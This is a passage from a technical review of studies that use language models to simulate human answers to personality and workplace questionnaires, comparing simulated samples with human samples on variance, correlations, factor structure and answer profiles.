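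Lyu and Zhang also calculated the average absolute difference per item between sets of 60 answers. Two attempts at the same user differed by 0.282 points, two users of the same type by 0.529, and two users of different types by 1.912. The answers do not follow one template per type, as the two ISTPs who disagree about creative expression also show. Still, users of different types were 3.6 times as far apart as users of the same type. GPT-4o knew the types, so it may have exaggerated the differences between them, and measuring any exaggeration would require real questionnaires.

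Lyu and Zhang averaged GPT-4o's answers with GPT-3.5's and got 89.16, compared with 91.73 for GPT-4o alone. If random noise were the main problem with the role-played answers, averaging more of them should have helped. So the two models probably differ in ways that averaging does not cancel.

### Steady answers can be wrong

Suppose the real Joan spends her evenings in amateur dramatics, which her description omits. The model might answer "Keep in the background" with a 5 every time it plays her, while she would answer 2. The variance is zero and the error is 3 points. In general, if *y* is the person's real answer and *b* is the difference between *y* and the average of a very large number of simulated answers, then

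expected squared error of an average of *T* answers = *b*² + *v* / *T*,

where *v* is the run-to-run variance for that person and item. Repeats provide an estimate of *v* but no information about *b*.

In the European data from *Answering the persona, not the person*, systematic error was much larger than run-to-run noise. GPT-5-mini's average answers were shifted by 0.50 human standard deviations, which alone adds at least 0.25 to the squared error (in units of human variance). Run-to-run noise adds 0.098 for a single call and 0.02 for an average of five calls.

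Low variance also doesn't show that an item is good when the model gives nearly everyone the same answer, as GPT-5-mini did about interest in politics. If the four questions listed earlier from that study made up a whole questionnaire, ROME's formula would give the question about interest in politics a reliability of 0.97. In ROME, such an item would probably get a low importance score because the types would hardly differ on it, so using the reliability score alone would be riskier.

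Variance also depends on where the average lies on the scale. For example, if a model's leaning on an item varies from call to call around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model rounds it to the nearest permitted answer from −3 to +3, the answers have a variance of about 1.08. If the leaning is centred on +3 instead, it varies just as much, but the variance of the answers is only about 0.40 because no answer can be higher than +3.

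This makes ROME's two scores hard to separate. An item can get a very high importance score only if introverts and extraverts answer near opposite ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary. Such an item also tends to get a high reliability score, so reliability may partly measure the same thing as importance.

ROME also gives each item only one reliability score. An item about art may get steady answers from users who post about films and erratic answers from everyone else, but ROME gives it the same weight for all of them. Calculating variance separately for each user might be more useful, but it would require querying a large model about every new user, which ROME is designed to avoid.

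Lyu and Zhang could not check the role-played answers against real ones because they had no completed questionnaires, which they describe as costly, intrusive and often impractical to collect. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* compared predictions made from people's writing with those people's real scores, and most models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for people in general. A model that relies on the same general prediction every time will show very little variation between repeated answers.

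### Checking steadiness against real answers

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, went back to their 20 repeats for each of 30 Lithuanian employees and treated them as a forecast. If 15 of the 20 simulated answers to an item are 4, the forecast gives a 75% chance that the real employee answered 4. They scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, which for an item with *K* answer options is

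RPS = Σₖ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)² / (*K* − 1).

*F*ₖ is the forecast probability of an answer no higher than *k*, and *O*ₖ is 1 if the real answer was no higher than *k* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If all 20 repeated answers to a five-point item are 4, the forecast scores 0 if the employee answered 4 but 0.5 if the employee answered 2. A vaguer forecast, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 for answers 1 to 5, scores 0.14 in both cases. If the real answer must be 2 or 4, the confident forecast does better on average only if it is right more than about 72% of the time.

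The models' repeated answers varied far too little given how inaccurate their forecasts were. Those forecasts were 41% to 104% worse (median 57%) than forecasts based on the answer frequencies of 163 other employees. The repeated answers to each item were spread over the equivalent of about 1.4 equally likely answers (a median entropy of 0.32), compared with 3.9 for those employees (1.36). For all 31 models, the pooled simulated answers for everyone in the panel forecast each employee's answers better than the repeated simulations of that employee alone.

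This is strong evidence that the variation between repeats understates how wrong a simulated answer may be. It is weaker evidence against ROME, which only requires the variances to rank items in roughly the right order. A model's answers could vary far too little on every item and still vary less on the items it gets right.

The same study contains a hint that this can happen. It also tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. All 14 matched the human answers less well on reverse-keyed items. Twelve were less certain about those items, but Clef Flash was more certain about them.

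Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, found clearer support. They gave GPT-4o the demographics and earlier survey answers of 88 crowd workers and had it predict each worker's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The average error was 0.97 points when the model gave its chosen number a probability above 75% and 1.47 points when the probability was lower, so keeping only the confident answers would have reduced the average error.

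That probability differs somewhat from agreement between repeats. GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of the worker, and the probability of each number depended on that summary and on the answers already written. A fresh call could produce a different summary. The confident answers may also have been mostly to easy questions that most people answer similarly, and Chan and colleagues did not compare the errors with those from always predicting the average answer. Their result supports using confidence to choose which answers to keep, but it does not show that confidence measured how well GPT-4o had modelled a particular worker.

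Consistency also did not guarantee accuracy when models judged people from longer texts. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' ratings of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences with the interviewees' own answers to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Every model gave highly consistent scores across repeated runs, but no correlation with the self-reports exceeded 0.27. The models rated personality directly instead of answering as the person, so this is indirect evidence about role-play.

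Questions with known right answers allow a larger test of whether agreement indicates accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers per question in each run. In every comparison, agreement between the answers correlated with the majority answer being right, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

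In a small follow-up, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1, with 36% of its high-agreement answers wrong. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in all three orders for only 56% of questions. Twenty repeats of a personality item could agree for the same reason if the scale always runs in the same direction. Reversing the scale in half of the calls would reveal such false agreement without adding calls.

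### When people disagree too

A model's answers could vary because people differ on the question. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several measures of a model's uncertainty rose and fell with disagreement in human groups, even though the models and the groups rarely preferred the same answer. The earlier *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) compared a range of these measures with the spread of human answers, and only two had a correlation above 0.3 in most models.

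If the link holds for personality items, weighting by reliability could reduce the weight of items that divide people, which can be very useful for telling them apart. Items that everyone answers alike are useless for this. When a description doesn't settle how someone would answer, the model playing that person will tend to vary more on items that divide people. Reducing an item's weight makes sense for that person, because the model is guessing. But the same reduced weight applies to people whose descriptions do settle the answer, and for them it makes much less sense.

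The amount of variation also does not show whether answers vary on the right items. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), models and human experts rated how strongly interviews expressed various personal values. DeepSeek's ratings varied between prompts almost exactly as much as the experts disagreed with one another, but not on the same values. Qwen matched the experts' pattern of disagreement best, with a correlation of only 0.457.

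Human answers are a better basis for weights. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used paired human and simulated answers to calculate how much weight to give the simulated ones when estimating a population average. For 26 of 68 behavioural-economics questions answered by GPT-4o, the best weight was zero, even though the model's average agreement with people was fairly high. In a political survey, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same answer for everyone on some of the most divisive questions, such as vote choice and Gaza. Those answers looked steady but contained little information about individual respondents.

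Variance is still a reasonable guide to how many repeats an item needs. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers agreed saved 60% of the calls with no increase in errors. If an item always gets the same answer, further calls waste money whether that answer is right or wrong.

Testing the reliability score would require some ROME users to fill in the 60 items. A researcher could then correlate each item's mean variance with the average error of its role-played answers. With 60 items, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.13, so even a moderate relationship should be detectable. Without such data, setting all the reliability scores to 1 is simpler and keeps the noisiest item in the questionnaire.

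## Comparing a simulated sample with a human sample

Researchers can tell whether a simulated sample resembles a human population only by comparing its answers with answers from humans. The two samples don't have to represent the same people, because the comparison is between groups.

The table lists six comparisons, roughly from easiest to hardest to match. The last column gives a simple statistical baseline that uses no language model. If the baseline resembles the human sample as closely as the model's answers do, the model's resemblance is weak evidence that it has captured anything about people.

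| What to compare | What failure looks like | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Item means | Some items too high and others too low, even if the scale average is right | Item means from a separate human sample |
| Spread | Hardly any answers at the ends of the scale | Independent draws from each item's human answers |
| Correlations between items | Items that are loosely related in people move together | Gaussian copula |
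| Internal consistency | Cronbach's alpha above the human value | Gaussian copula |
| Factor structure | Separate traits merge into one | The same comparison with the item labels shuffled |
| Whole answer profiles | Combinations that no real person gives, or only the most typical ones | Gaussian copula and a second human sample |

### The Lithuanian audit

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran most of these comparisons in one large audit, to which they added the experiments on personas, presentation and repeats described earlier. The human answers come from Šarkauskaitė's master's thesis, for which the 263 employees answered the 68 items in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first lockdown. The items form 12 subscales in four questionnaires, on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change, and engagement with change at the employee's own workplace. For the main comparison, the researchers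 gave each of the 37 models the full profiles of the same 100 employees and all the items in one call.

The thesis found that employees with more positive attitudes to change were more engaged in their work, and that more engaged employees rated their own performance higher. Psychologists call this kind of chain "mediation" and measure it by the indirect effect, which is the product of the strengths of the two links. Here the strengths were 0.42 and 0.39 in standardised units, so the indirect effect was 0.16.

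The audit's similarity score weights its five components as follows:

similarity = 0.25 *D* + 0.25 *C* + 0.20 *R* + 0.20 *M* + 0.10 *G*

- *D* (distributions) is 1 if every item has the same answer distribution in both samples and 0 if the distributions do not overlap.
- *C* (correlations) takes the correlations between all pairs of items in each sample and correlates the two lists.
- *R* (reliability) is 1 minus the difference in alpha on the 18-item scale for attitudes to change.
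- *M* (mediation) is 1 minus the difference in the indirect effect divided by 0.5, with a minimum of 0.
- *G* (groups) is the share of 96 differences between demographic groups that have the right direction, reduced if their average size is wrong.

### Means and spread

A scale's average can hide errors in individual items. Suppose people average 3 on both items of a two-item scale, while a simulated sample averages 2 on one and 4 on the other. The scale average is 3 in both samples, but a researcher who used the simulated answers to choose the better item could easily pick the wrong one.

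Wang, Zou and colleagues, in *Not Yet* (2024), raised this objection to earlier studies that compared only scale scores. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire and the 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Each model played 300 PersonaChat characters and 300 characters described by adjectives. The human samples had 1,559 and 7,204 people. The models reproduced the broad patterns but did worse on single items, the level that matters to questionnaire developers. Since the characters were not based on the people in the human samples, some of the differences may reflect different populations. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė avoided that problem by using their real respondents' profiles.

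The crudest error a model can make on an item is to answer it backwards. In their follow-up audit of October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the decision models mentioned earlier, which return probabilities instead of text. One, Microsoft-Decision-1, averaged 3.86 out of 5 on "I usually resist new ideas", whereas the employees averaged 1.86. It answered most negated statements as if they were positive. Checking one item with an obvious answer is enough to catch this error, or an analysis script that has flipped the scores in only one sample.

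GPT-5.4 mini almost always answered 2 to "I don't like changes". Its average of 1.99 was close to the real employees' average of 2.07 in the repeat experiment, but the standard deviation was 0.83 across the employees and 0.07 across its personas' averages.

Most models had a milder form of this problem, range restriction. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was 0.55 times the human value on the performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the engagement questionnaire. Each simulated employee's answers also varied too little from item to item, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. On average, about 5% of simulated answers were at the ends of the scale and 38% at the midpoint, compared with 27% and 21% of human answers.

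The number of participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given number of points is proportional to the variance of the answers. If the standard deviation used to plan the study is 0.55 times the true value, the planned sample will be only 0.55² = 0.30 times as large as it should be.

Independent random draws from the human answers to each item scored 0.997 on *D*. The best model on this component scored 0.90, and MiniMax M3, which had the highest total score, scored only 0.71. So anyone who already has human answers to the items gets better distributions by drawing from those answers than by using these models.

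### Correlations that are too strong

Random draws leave the items unrelated, so they are useless for studying relations between items, and they scored 0.01 on *C*. The highest-scoring model reached 0.81, about the same as a Gaussian copula fitted on the 163 employees whom the models did not play. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.92.

Like the Heterogeneity Alignment Index described earlier, *C* has the weakness of ignoring overall size. If three pairs of items correlate 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among people but 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the simulated sample, *C* is a perfect 1. The follow-up therefore also reports the average correlation between items, which was 0.36 for the median of 47 text-generating models and 0.22 among the employees.

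Another measure in use has a more serious flaw, because it depends only on how each demographic group answers each question. Shuffling the answers among the members of a group does not change it. Kumagae and Kaneko found that independent draws scored 0.994 on this measure for one survey, compared with 0.995 between two halves of the human data. Researchers can learn about respondents from correlations only if they calculate them across individuals.

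Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call the excessive correlations over-coherence. These correlations inflate alpha, which was higher than the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. The median difference was only 0.05, but small changes in a high alpha can reflect large changes in the correlations. In the follow-up, the median subscale alpha was 0.88 for the typical model and 0.81 for people. On a six-item scale, that corresponds to an average correlation between items of 0.55 instead of 0.42. A researcher who piloted a new scale on a simulated sample like this would overestimate its reliability.

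Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute part of the inflation to range restriction. A smaller spread alone leaves alpha unchanged, as noted earlier, so the simulated answers must also lack much of the variation that makes a real person answer two similar items differently.

Subscales also tend to merge in the simulated answers. In a common test, two subscales count as distinct if the average correlation between items from different subscales, relative to the average correlation within each subscale, gives a ratio below 0.85. Among the employees, 33% of pairs failed this test, compared with 67% of the models' pairs for which the ratio could be calculated.

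Factor analysis looks at the same problem more systematically. It explains the correlations by a few underlying factors and gives each item a loading on each factor, which is the strength of their relation. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings in two samples:

φ = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the loadings of item *i* in the human and simulated samples. By convention, a φ of 0.85 is a fair match and 0.95 is practically identical. But φ can be high even when loadings are paired with the wrong items. For example, comparing loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the same three numbers in any other order gives a φ of at least 0.97. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels in each simulated solution 500 times and checked whether the true labels gave a better match than 95% of the shuffles.

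| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat the shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, but the performance questionnaire provides much better evidence that the models reproduced a human structure. Every model with a usable factor solution on the performance questionnaire did better than the shuffles, and the seven models that failed had no usable solution.

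### Right direction, wrong size

Most uses of a questionnaire concern relations between whole scales, and the models mostly got the direction of these relations right. In 36 of the 37 simulated samples, better attitudes to change were associated with more engagement, and more engagement with better performance. All 37 models also reproduced the direction of the differences in total scores between managers and other employees.

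The sizes were much less accurate. The median indirect effect was 0.42, more than twice the human effect of 0.16, and for five models it was between 0.69 and 1.19. All five scored 0 on *M*. Independent draws have an indirect effect of about zero, which is also wrong, but they score 1 − 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.68. A typical model therefore scores lower on mediation than a sample with no relations. The low score is fair because a study planned around an effect of 0.42 would have far too few participants to find one of 0.16.

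Some of the simulated relations had no clear human counterpart. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven chains of scales whose indirect effects were not statistically significant among the employees. When they pooled all the models' respondents, four of the seven had a significant indirect effect larger than 0.10. For example, the chain from beliefs about change through feelings about change to task performance had an indirect effect of 0.05 among the employees and 0.23 in the pooled sample.

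The pooled sample has 3,673 simulated respondents, so it can detect effects that the human sample of 263 is too small to detect, and a nonsignificant human effect need not be zero. The results for individual models are more convincing because each model has only about 100 respondents. The median model produced two of the seven false effects, and GPT-5.4 mini produced six. In the follow-up, a copula produced none.

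Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested whether simulated data could replace human data in a prediction. They fitted a regression on one group of employees to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, and it explained 28% of the variance in a held-out group. When they fitted it on simulated respondents instead, the average *R*² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for everyone. Regressions fitted on data from four of the models matched the one fitted on human data, but MiniMax M3's did not (−0.24). The test combines two kinds of error, because a wrong average level of performance can ruin the prediction even if the relations between the variables are right.

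### How good is a score of 0.81?

The table compares total scores on the audit's similarity measure.

| Sample | Similarity to the 263 employees |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula fitted on all 263 employees | 0.94 |
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Gaussian copula fitted on the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Median model | 0.71 |
| Worst model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.59 |
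| Average of all 37 models' answers | 0.56 |
| Independent draws for each item | 0.44 |

The best of 37 language models did no better than a copula, a statistical model that has no built-in knowledge of work or people. The comparison arguably favors the copula, because it uses real employees' answers to the same 68 items, while the language model gets only the profile of the person it plays.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė have two answers. The first is to fit the copula without the 100 employees whom the models played, which lowers its score from 0.94 to 0.82. The second, mentioned earlier, is to give a copula the same 11 profile fields, which didn't improve its score on people outside its training data. They conclude that most of a model's success can be recovered from how the items correlate among people.

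This shows that the profile adds little, but the copula still has the advantage of 163 people's answers. A copula can't be fitted to a new questionnaire that nobody has answered, so a score of 0.81 without any human answers would be quite an achievement. But without human answers, a researcher could not know to pick MiniMax M3 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Showing six models the complete answers of three other employees did not improve their average score, which went from 0.664 to 0.658.

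The ranking also depends on the weights. With more weight on mediation and group differences, the best model scores 0.80 and the copula fitted on the other employees scores 0.70. The mediation component is particularly unstable. MiniMax M3 scored 0.998 on it, but the real answers of the 100 employees scored only 0.71, because an indirect effect varies a lot between samples of this size. If MiniMax M3 had also scored 0.71 on mediation, its total would have been about 0.76.

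The 0.89 for real answers is itself inflated, because the 100 employees who gave them are among the 263 they are compared with. In the follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the 100 employees alone as the standard and compared them with random samples of 100 from the others. These human samples scored 0.79 on average. Eight models scored higher, and the best, MiniMax M2.7, reached 0.84.

With samples of only 100, the total score cannot show whether the best models imitate people better than other people do, but some of its components can. On answer distributions, the second human sample scored 0.99 and no model exceeded 0.90. The models made up the difference on mediation and group differences, where two real samples of this size differ so much that the scores depend heavily on chance.

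The follow-up added 11 later releases, and in 8 of 10 product lines the newest release scored below its predecessor from the original audit. Five of these drops were larger than sampling noise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61, down from 0.74 for Opus 4.8. The mediation component accounted for much of the largest drops, so their size is uncertain. Without it, the newest release still scored lower in nine of the ten lines. Researchers who have validated one version of a model therefore can't assume the next will be at least as good.

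### Memorised items and averaged models

The models might have done well because these questionnaires were in their training data. To test this, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each model an item's number and asked for its wording, or showed it one item and asked for the next. They counted an answer as recall if it was nearly identical to the published Lithuanian wording. The highest recall rate for any model was 4.7%, and 22 models recalled no items. Across models, recall had almost no correlation with similarity to the human sample (−0.04).

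This makes memorised Lithuanian wording an unlikely explanation, and it was never a very strong one because the prompt already contains the wording. Knowledge of published findings, such as which items belong together or how engagement relates to performance, would help a model more, but the probe did not test for that. One model, GLM 5.1, could reproduce English versions of some performance items, so its training data included at least some text about that questionnaire.

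Averaging the answers of all 37 models for each employee, in the hope that their errors would cancel, gave a score of 0.56, lower than that of any single model. If three models answer 2, 3 and 4, their average is 3, and repeating this for every item and employee removes most of the remaining variety. The averaged sample scored 0 on mediation.

Averaging the answers of 37 real people for each profile would also remove variety, so this result doesn't show that combining models can't work. Taking each simulated respondent from a different model would keep more of the variety. But combining models may still help little, because the models resembled one another about as much as the typical model resembled the employees (0.73 and 0.71).

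### Models that return probabilities

Decision models look like a remedy for range restriction because they give a full distribution for every item. They are also very cheap. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė spent $1.27 in total to run fourteen of them for 100 employees.

The researcher still has to turn the probabilities into answers. Suppose a model gives answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected answer is 3.3, which rounds to 3. The most probable answer is 4, and a random draw could give any answer from 1 to 5.

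Random draws brought the answer distributions much closer to the human ones, with scores of 0.83 to 0.96 on *D*. But they lowered the correlation component for every model, in seven cases by more than half, because each item's answer is drawn independently. Rounding preserved more of the correlations, but gave distributions about as poor as those of text-generating models. With rounding, 13 of the 14 decision models had a lower total score than GPT-5.4 mini. The best, Jev 1.13, scored 0.68 with rounding and 0.79 with the most probable answer, a difference due mostly to the unstable mediation component. Researchers should therefore choose the method before they see the scores.

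GPT-6 Luna, which is available in both forms, scored 0.57 on correlations when it wrote its answers and 0.34 when it returned probabilities, although the prompts also differed. Of the 47 text-generating models, 33 beat every decision model on correlations, at least with rounded or most probable answers. Decision models are better suited to estimating how a population answers each item. Their probabilities, averaged over the 100 profiles, were much closer to the employees' answer distributions than their rounded answers were.

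### Whole answer profiles

A simulated sample can match a human sample on every item and every pair of items and still have the wrong combinations of answers. Suppose real people say yes to either none or two of three questions, simulated people say yes to either one or all three, and the four possible combinations in each sample are equally common. In both samples, half the people say yes to each question and no two questions correlate, but no simulated person gives the same three answers as any real one.

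One way to compare whole profiles is to train a classifier to tell real and simulated respondents apart. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, classifiers given one of each could pick out the simulated respondent about 99% of the time for the median language model. They did no better than chance when a Gaussian copula generated the simulated respondents. The test is very sensitive, but a classifier can succeed just by detecting too many midpoint answers, so its success doesn't show whether the combinations of answers are wrong.

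Kumagae and Kaneko measure this more directly with the respondent coverage gap, the ratio that they used in the experiments described earlier. They treat each person's complete set of answers as a point and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. To judge whether that distance is large, they compare it with the distance to the nearest other real person:

coverage gap = *d*(real → simulated) / *d*(real → other real)

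Each *d* is the 95th percentile of the distances, so the measure mainly reflects people who are hard to match. A second ratio, the off-support ratio, uses the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person and has the same denominator. Both ratios should be about 1 if the simulated sample is as good as another human sample.

Here is an invented example with five people and two items. Distance is the total difference in points, and the largest distance replaces the 95th percentile.

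| Sample | Answers to the two items | Coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, 4 and 4, 5 and 5 | | |
| Mismatched | 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 3, 4 and 2, 5 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All typical | 3 and 3, five times | 2 | 0 |

Every real person is 2 points from the nearest other real person. In the mismatched sample, the distribution of answers to each question matches the human sample exactly, but the real person who answered 1 and 1 is 4 points from every simulated person, which gives a coverage gap of 4 / 2 = 2. The simulated person who answered 1 and 5 is also 4 points from every real person. In the sample of typical people, every simulated person is realistic, but the real people at the extremes have no simulated counterpart. The coverage gap is the same for both samples, but the off-support ratio differs.

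Kumagae and Kaneko applied this to 100 questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each of several hundred demographic groups, six models produced 100 simulated respondents, and the researchers compared them with 100 real members of the group. Both surveys are about values and politics, so the results may not carry over to personality questionnaires.

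| Source of respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws for each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with corrected distributions | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer at random from the group's real answers. But when Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the simulated answers so that every question had the human distribution (last row), the models did slightly better than random draws. The models' combinations of answers were therefore somewhat more realistic than chance, which the wrong distributions on individual questions had obscured. The copula was still clearly better. It had the advantage of using the group's own answers, but when the researchers fitted it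 on 100 different members of each group, its coverage gap was 1.09 on the first survey and 1.11 on the second, still lower than any model's.

The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B had an off-support ratio of 0.72 on the World Values Survey, so its simulated respondents stayed close to common types of people and missed the rest, which would make a minority opinion hard to find. Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 1.21 on the election survey, so some of its simulated respondents had combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. This could produce a minority opinion that does not exist.

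Whether a simulation beats random draws depends on how much weight the measure gives to people who are hard to match. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median distance instead of the 95th percentile, the three models that favoured typical people beat random draws in five of six cases. So a simulation may be adequate for the average member of a group but poor for its unusual members.

Simulating more respondents improves coverage only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, random draws reached a coverage gap of 1.00 on the World Values Survey, while the three models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13. If the trend continued, the models would need at least 500,000 simulated respondents to cover 100 real people as well as 100 other real people do.

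## Predicting answers to one questionnaire from answers to another

Suppose a company gave its staff a Big Five questionnaire last year and now wishes it had measured their stress as well. It could try to estimate the missing answers by giving a language model each person's real answers to the first questionnaire and prompting it to answer a stress questionnaire as that person. This kind of persona requires no further data collection, and it describes personality far more directly than age or occupation does.

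### Twenty answers in, nine scales out

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They used data from 816 people in China who filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales during the COVID-19 pandemic. The other scales covered stress, anxiety, coping, self-compassion, resilience, intolerance of uncertainty, control of emotions, perception of risk and attitudes to the future. The prompt listed the 20 Big Five statements with the person's answers, such as "You have frequent mood swings: Agree". The model then rated statements from the other scales, such as "I keep my emotions to myself". Seven models did this, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

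Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in how the scales relate to each other. They correlated each Big Five trait with each of the other scales, once using people's real scores and once using the simulated ones, and fitted a line through the results:

simulated correlation = *a* + *k* × human correlation

The R² of this line measures whether the same relations are strong, weak, positive or negative in both sets, and the slope *k* measures whether they are the same size. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, R² was 0.92 and *k* was 1.42. R² exceeded 0.88 for the other models too. Shuffling the 20 statements or asking for one answer at a time barely changed the slope. The correlations among the nine simulated scales also matched the human pattern (R² = 0.91), although the prompt contained no answers from any of those scales.

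The match to individuals was much weaker. Across the five models with reported figures, simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.37 to 0.44 with the same people's real scores, explaining 14% to 20% of the variance. Liu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because the strength of the relationship between the Big Five and stress limits how well any method can predict one from the other. That is fair if the aim is to study how traits relate, but a company that wants to know who is stressed still needs accurate predictions for individuals.

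### Does the model just compare the wording?

Similar wording can make answers easy to predict here too, as it did with the invented biographies. Liu and colleagues therefore built a baseline that predicted each score from the Big Five answers, weighted by how close the items were in meaning. Its R² was only 0.52. Algorithms trained on the participants' own data did slightly better than the language models.

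The baseline's correlations were nearly as spread out as Gemini's but less accurate, which lowered its regression slope to 0.99. Liu and colleagues take this slope as evidence that the baseline did not exaggerate the correlations and that exaggerating them requires more abstract reasoning. But a regression slope equals the correlation between the two sets of values times the ratio of their standard deviations, so it also falls when the points scatter around the line. The ratio of standard deviations was 0.99 / √0.52 = 1.37 for the baseline and 1.42 / √0.92 = 1.48 for Gemini.

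A better text-based baseline might also have come closer. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* describes SurveyBot3000, a model fine-tuned to estimate correlations from the wording of items. In a preregistered test, its estimates for pairs of scales correlated .84 with the human values, an R² of 0.71. The scales were different, so this only suggests that 0.52 is low for a text-based baseline.

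Similar wording is only part of the explanation. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) had GPT-4o predict one attitude from another for all pairs of 64 statements on American social issues. The resulting correlations agreed with those from 376 people at *r* = .77, and at .72 for only the pairs with dissimilar wording. GPT-4o can evidently predict associations between views on different topics, such as guns and climate change.

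Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked models to estimate the correlation between two items without simulating people. Over 249 pairs, GPT-4o's estimates correlated 0.78 with the real values and Claude 3 Opus's 0.80. The median estimate of a group of psychologists reached 0.90, and PersonalityMap, a specialised model trained on such correlations, reached 0.91. A researcher who only wants to know which traits go together can ask a model for the correlations instead of simulating 816 people.

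### What the reasoning traces suggest

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Liu and colleagues used these texts to work out how the models made their predictions. According to them, the model first condenses the 20 answers into a short description of the person, for example as sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic, and then answers the new items based on that description.

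To check which information the models used, the researchers had other models read each text and list the Big Five items it relied on. The models relied on the right traits. Their emphasis on each trait correlated 0.98 with its importance in a regression trained on the human data, compared with 0.79 for the wording-based baseline. They were poor at picking the most informative items within a trait, and the correlation for single items was only 0.21.

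Gemini also did almost as well with the sketch alone as with the answers alone. Its average correlation with people's real scores was 0.345 with the sketch, 0.374 with the answers and 0.389 with both. For three of the five models, adding the sketch to the answers raised the correlation by only 0.003. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sketch contains new, "emergent" information about how traits combine, but it can't contain new information about the person, because the model wrote it from the same 20 answers. More likely, the sketch helps because it does some of the model's reasoning in advance.

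A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answers, so Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a simple predictor on the models' internal activations just before each answer. The predictor recovered the human pattern of correlations fairly well in all nine models, even small ones whose own answers showed only weak relations. But the activations also carry the persona's answers, and the predictor learned from real people's answers to the new items. It could have learned the human relations from these two sets of answers alone, so the result is weak evidence that the models represent them.

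### The right pattern at the wrong size

All the models that Liu and colleagues tested had slopes above 1, so their correlations were too strong, as they were among the simulated employees of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė. Liu and colleagues explain this as noise filtering. Real people answer carelessly or inconsistently, which weakens the correlations between their scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

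The human scales had an average reliability (alpha) of 0.75. Between two scales with that reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.30. Correcting for this would lower Gemini's slope from 1.42 to about 1.07, and Liu and colleagues report that the corrected slopes of all models were close to 1. On this account, the models reproduce the relations that people would show if their answers contained no measurement error.

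Some of the other evidence for this account is less convincing. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 309 most attentive participants, the human correlations grew by a factor of just 1.08. They also added random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, which lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12, but noise weakens any correlation, whatever made it strong. More interestingly, linear regression also exaggerated the correlations, even though it has no representation of an ideal respondent.

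There is a simple reason for that. Let *R* be the correlation between the regression's predictions and the real scores. The predictions leave out everything in the scores that is unrelated to the Big Five answers, so for each trait

correlation with the predicted score = correlation with the real score / *R*.

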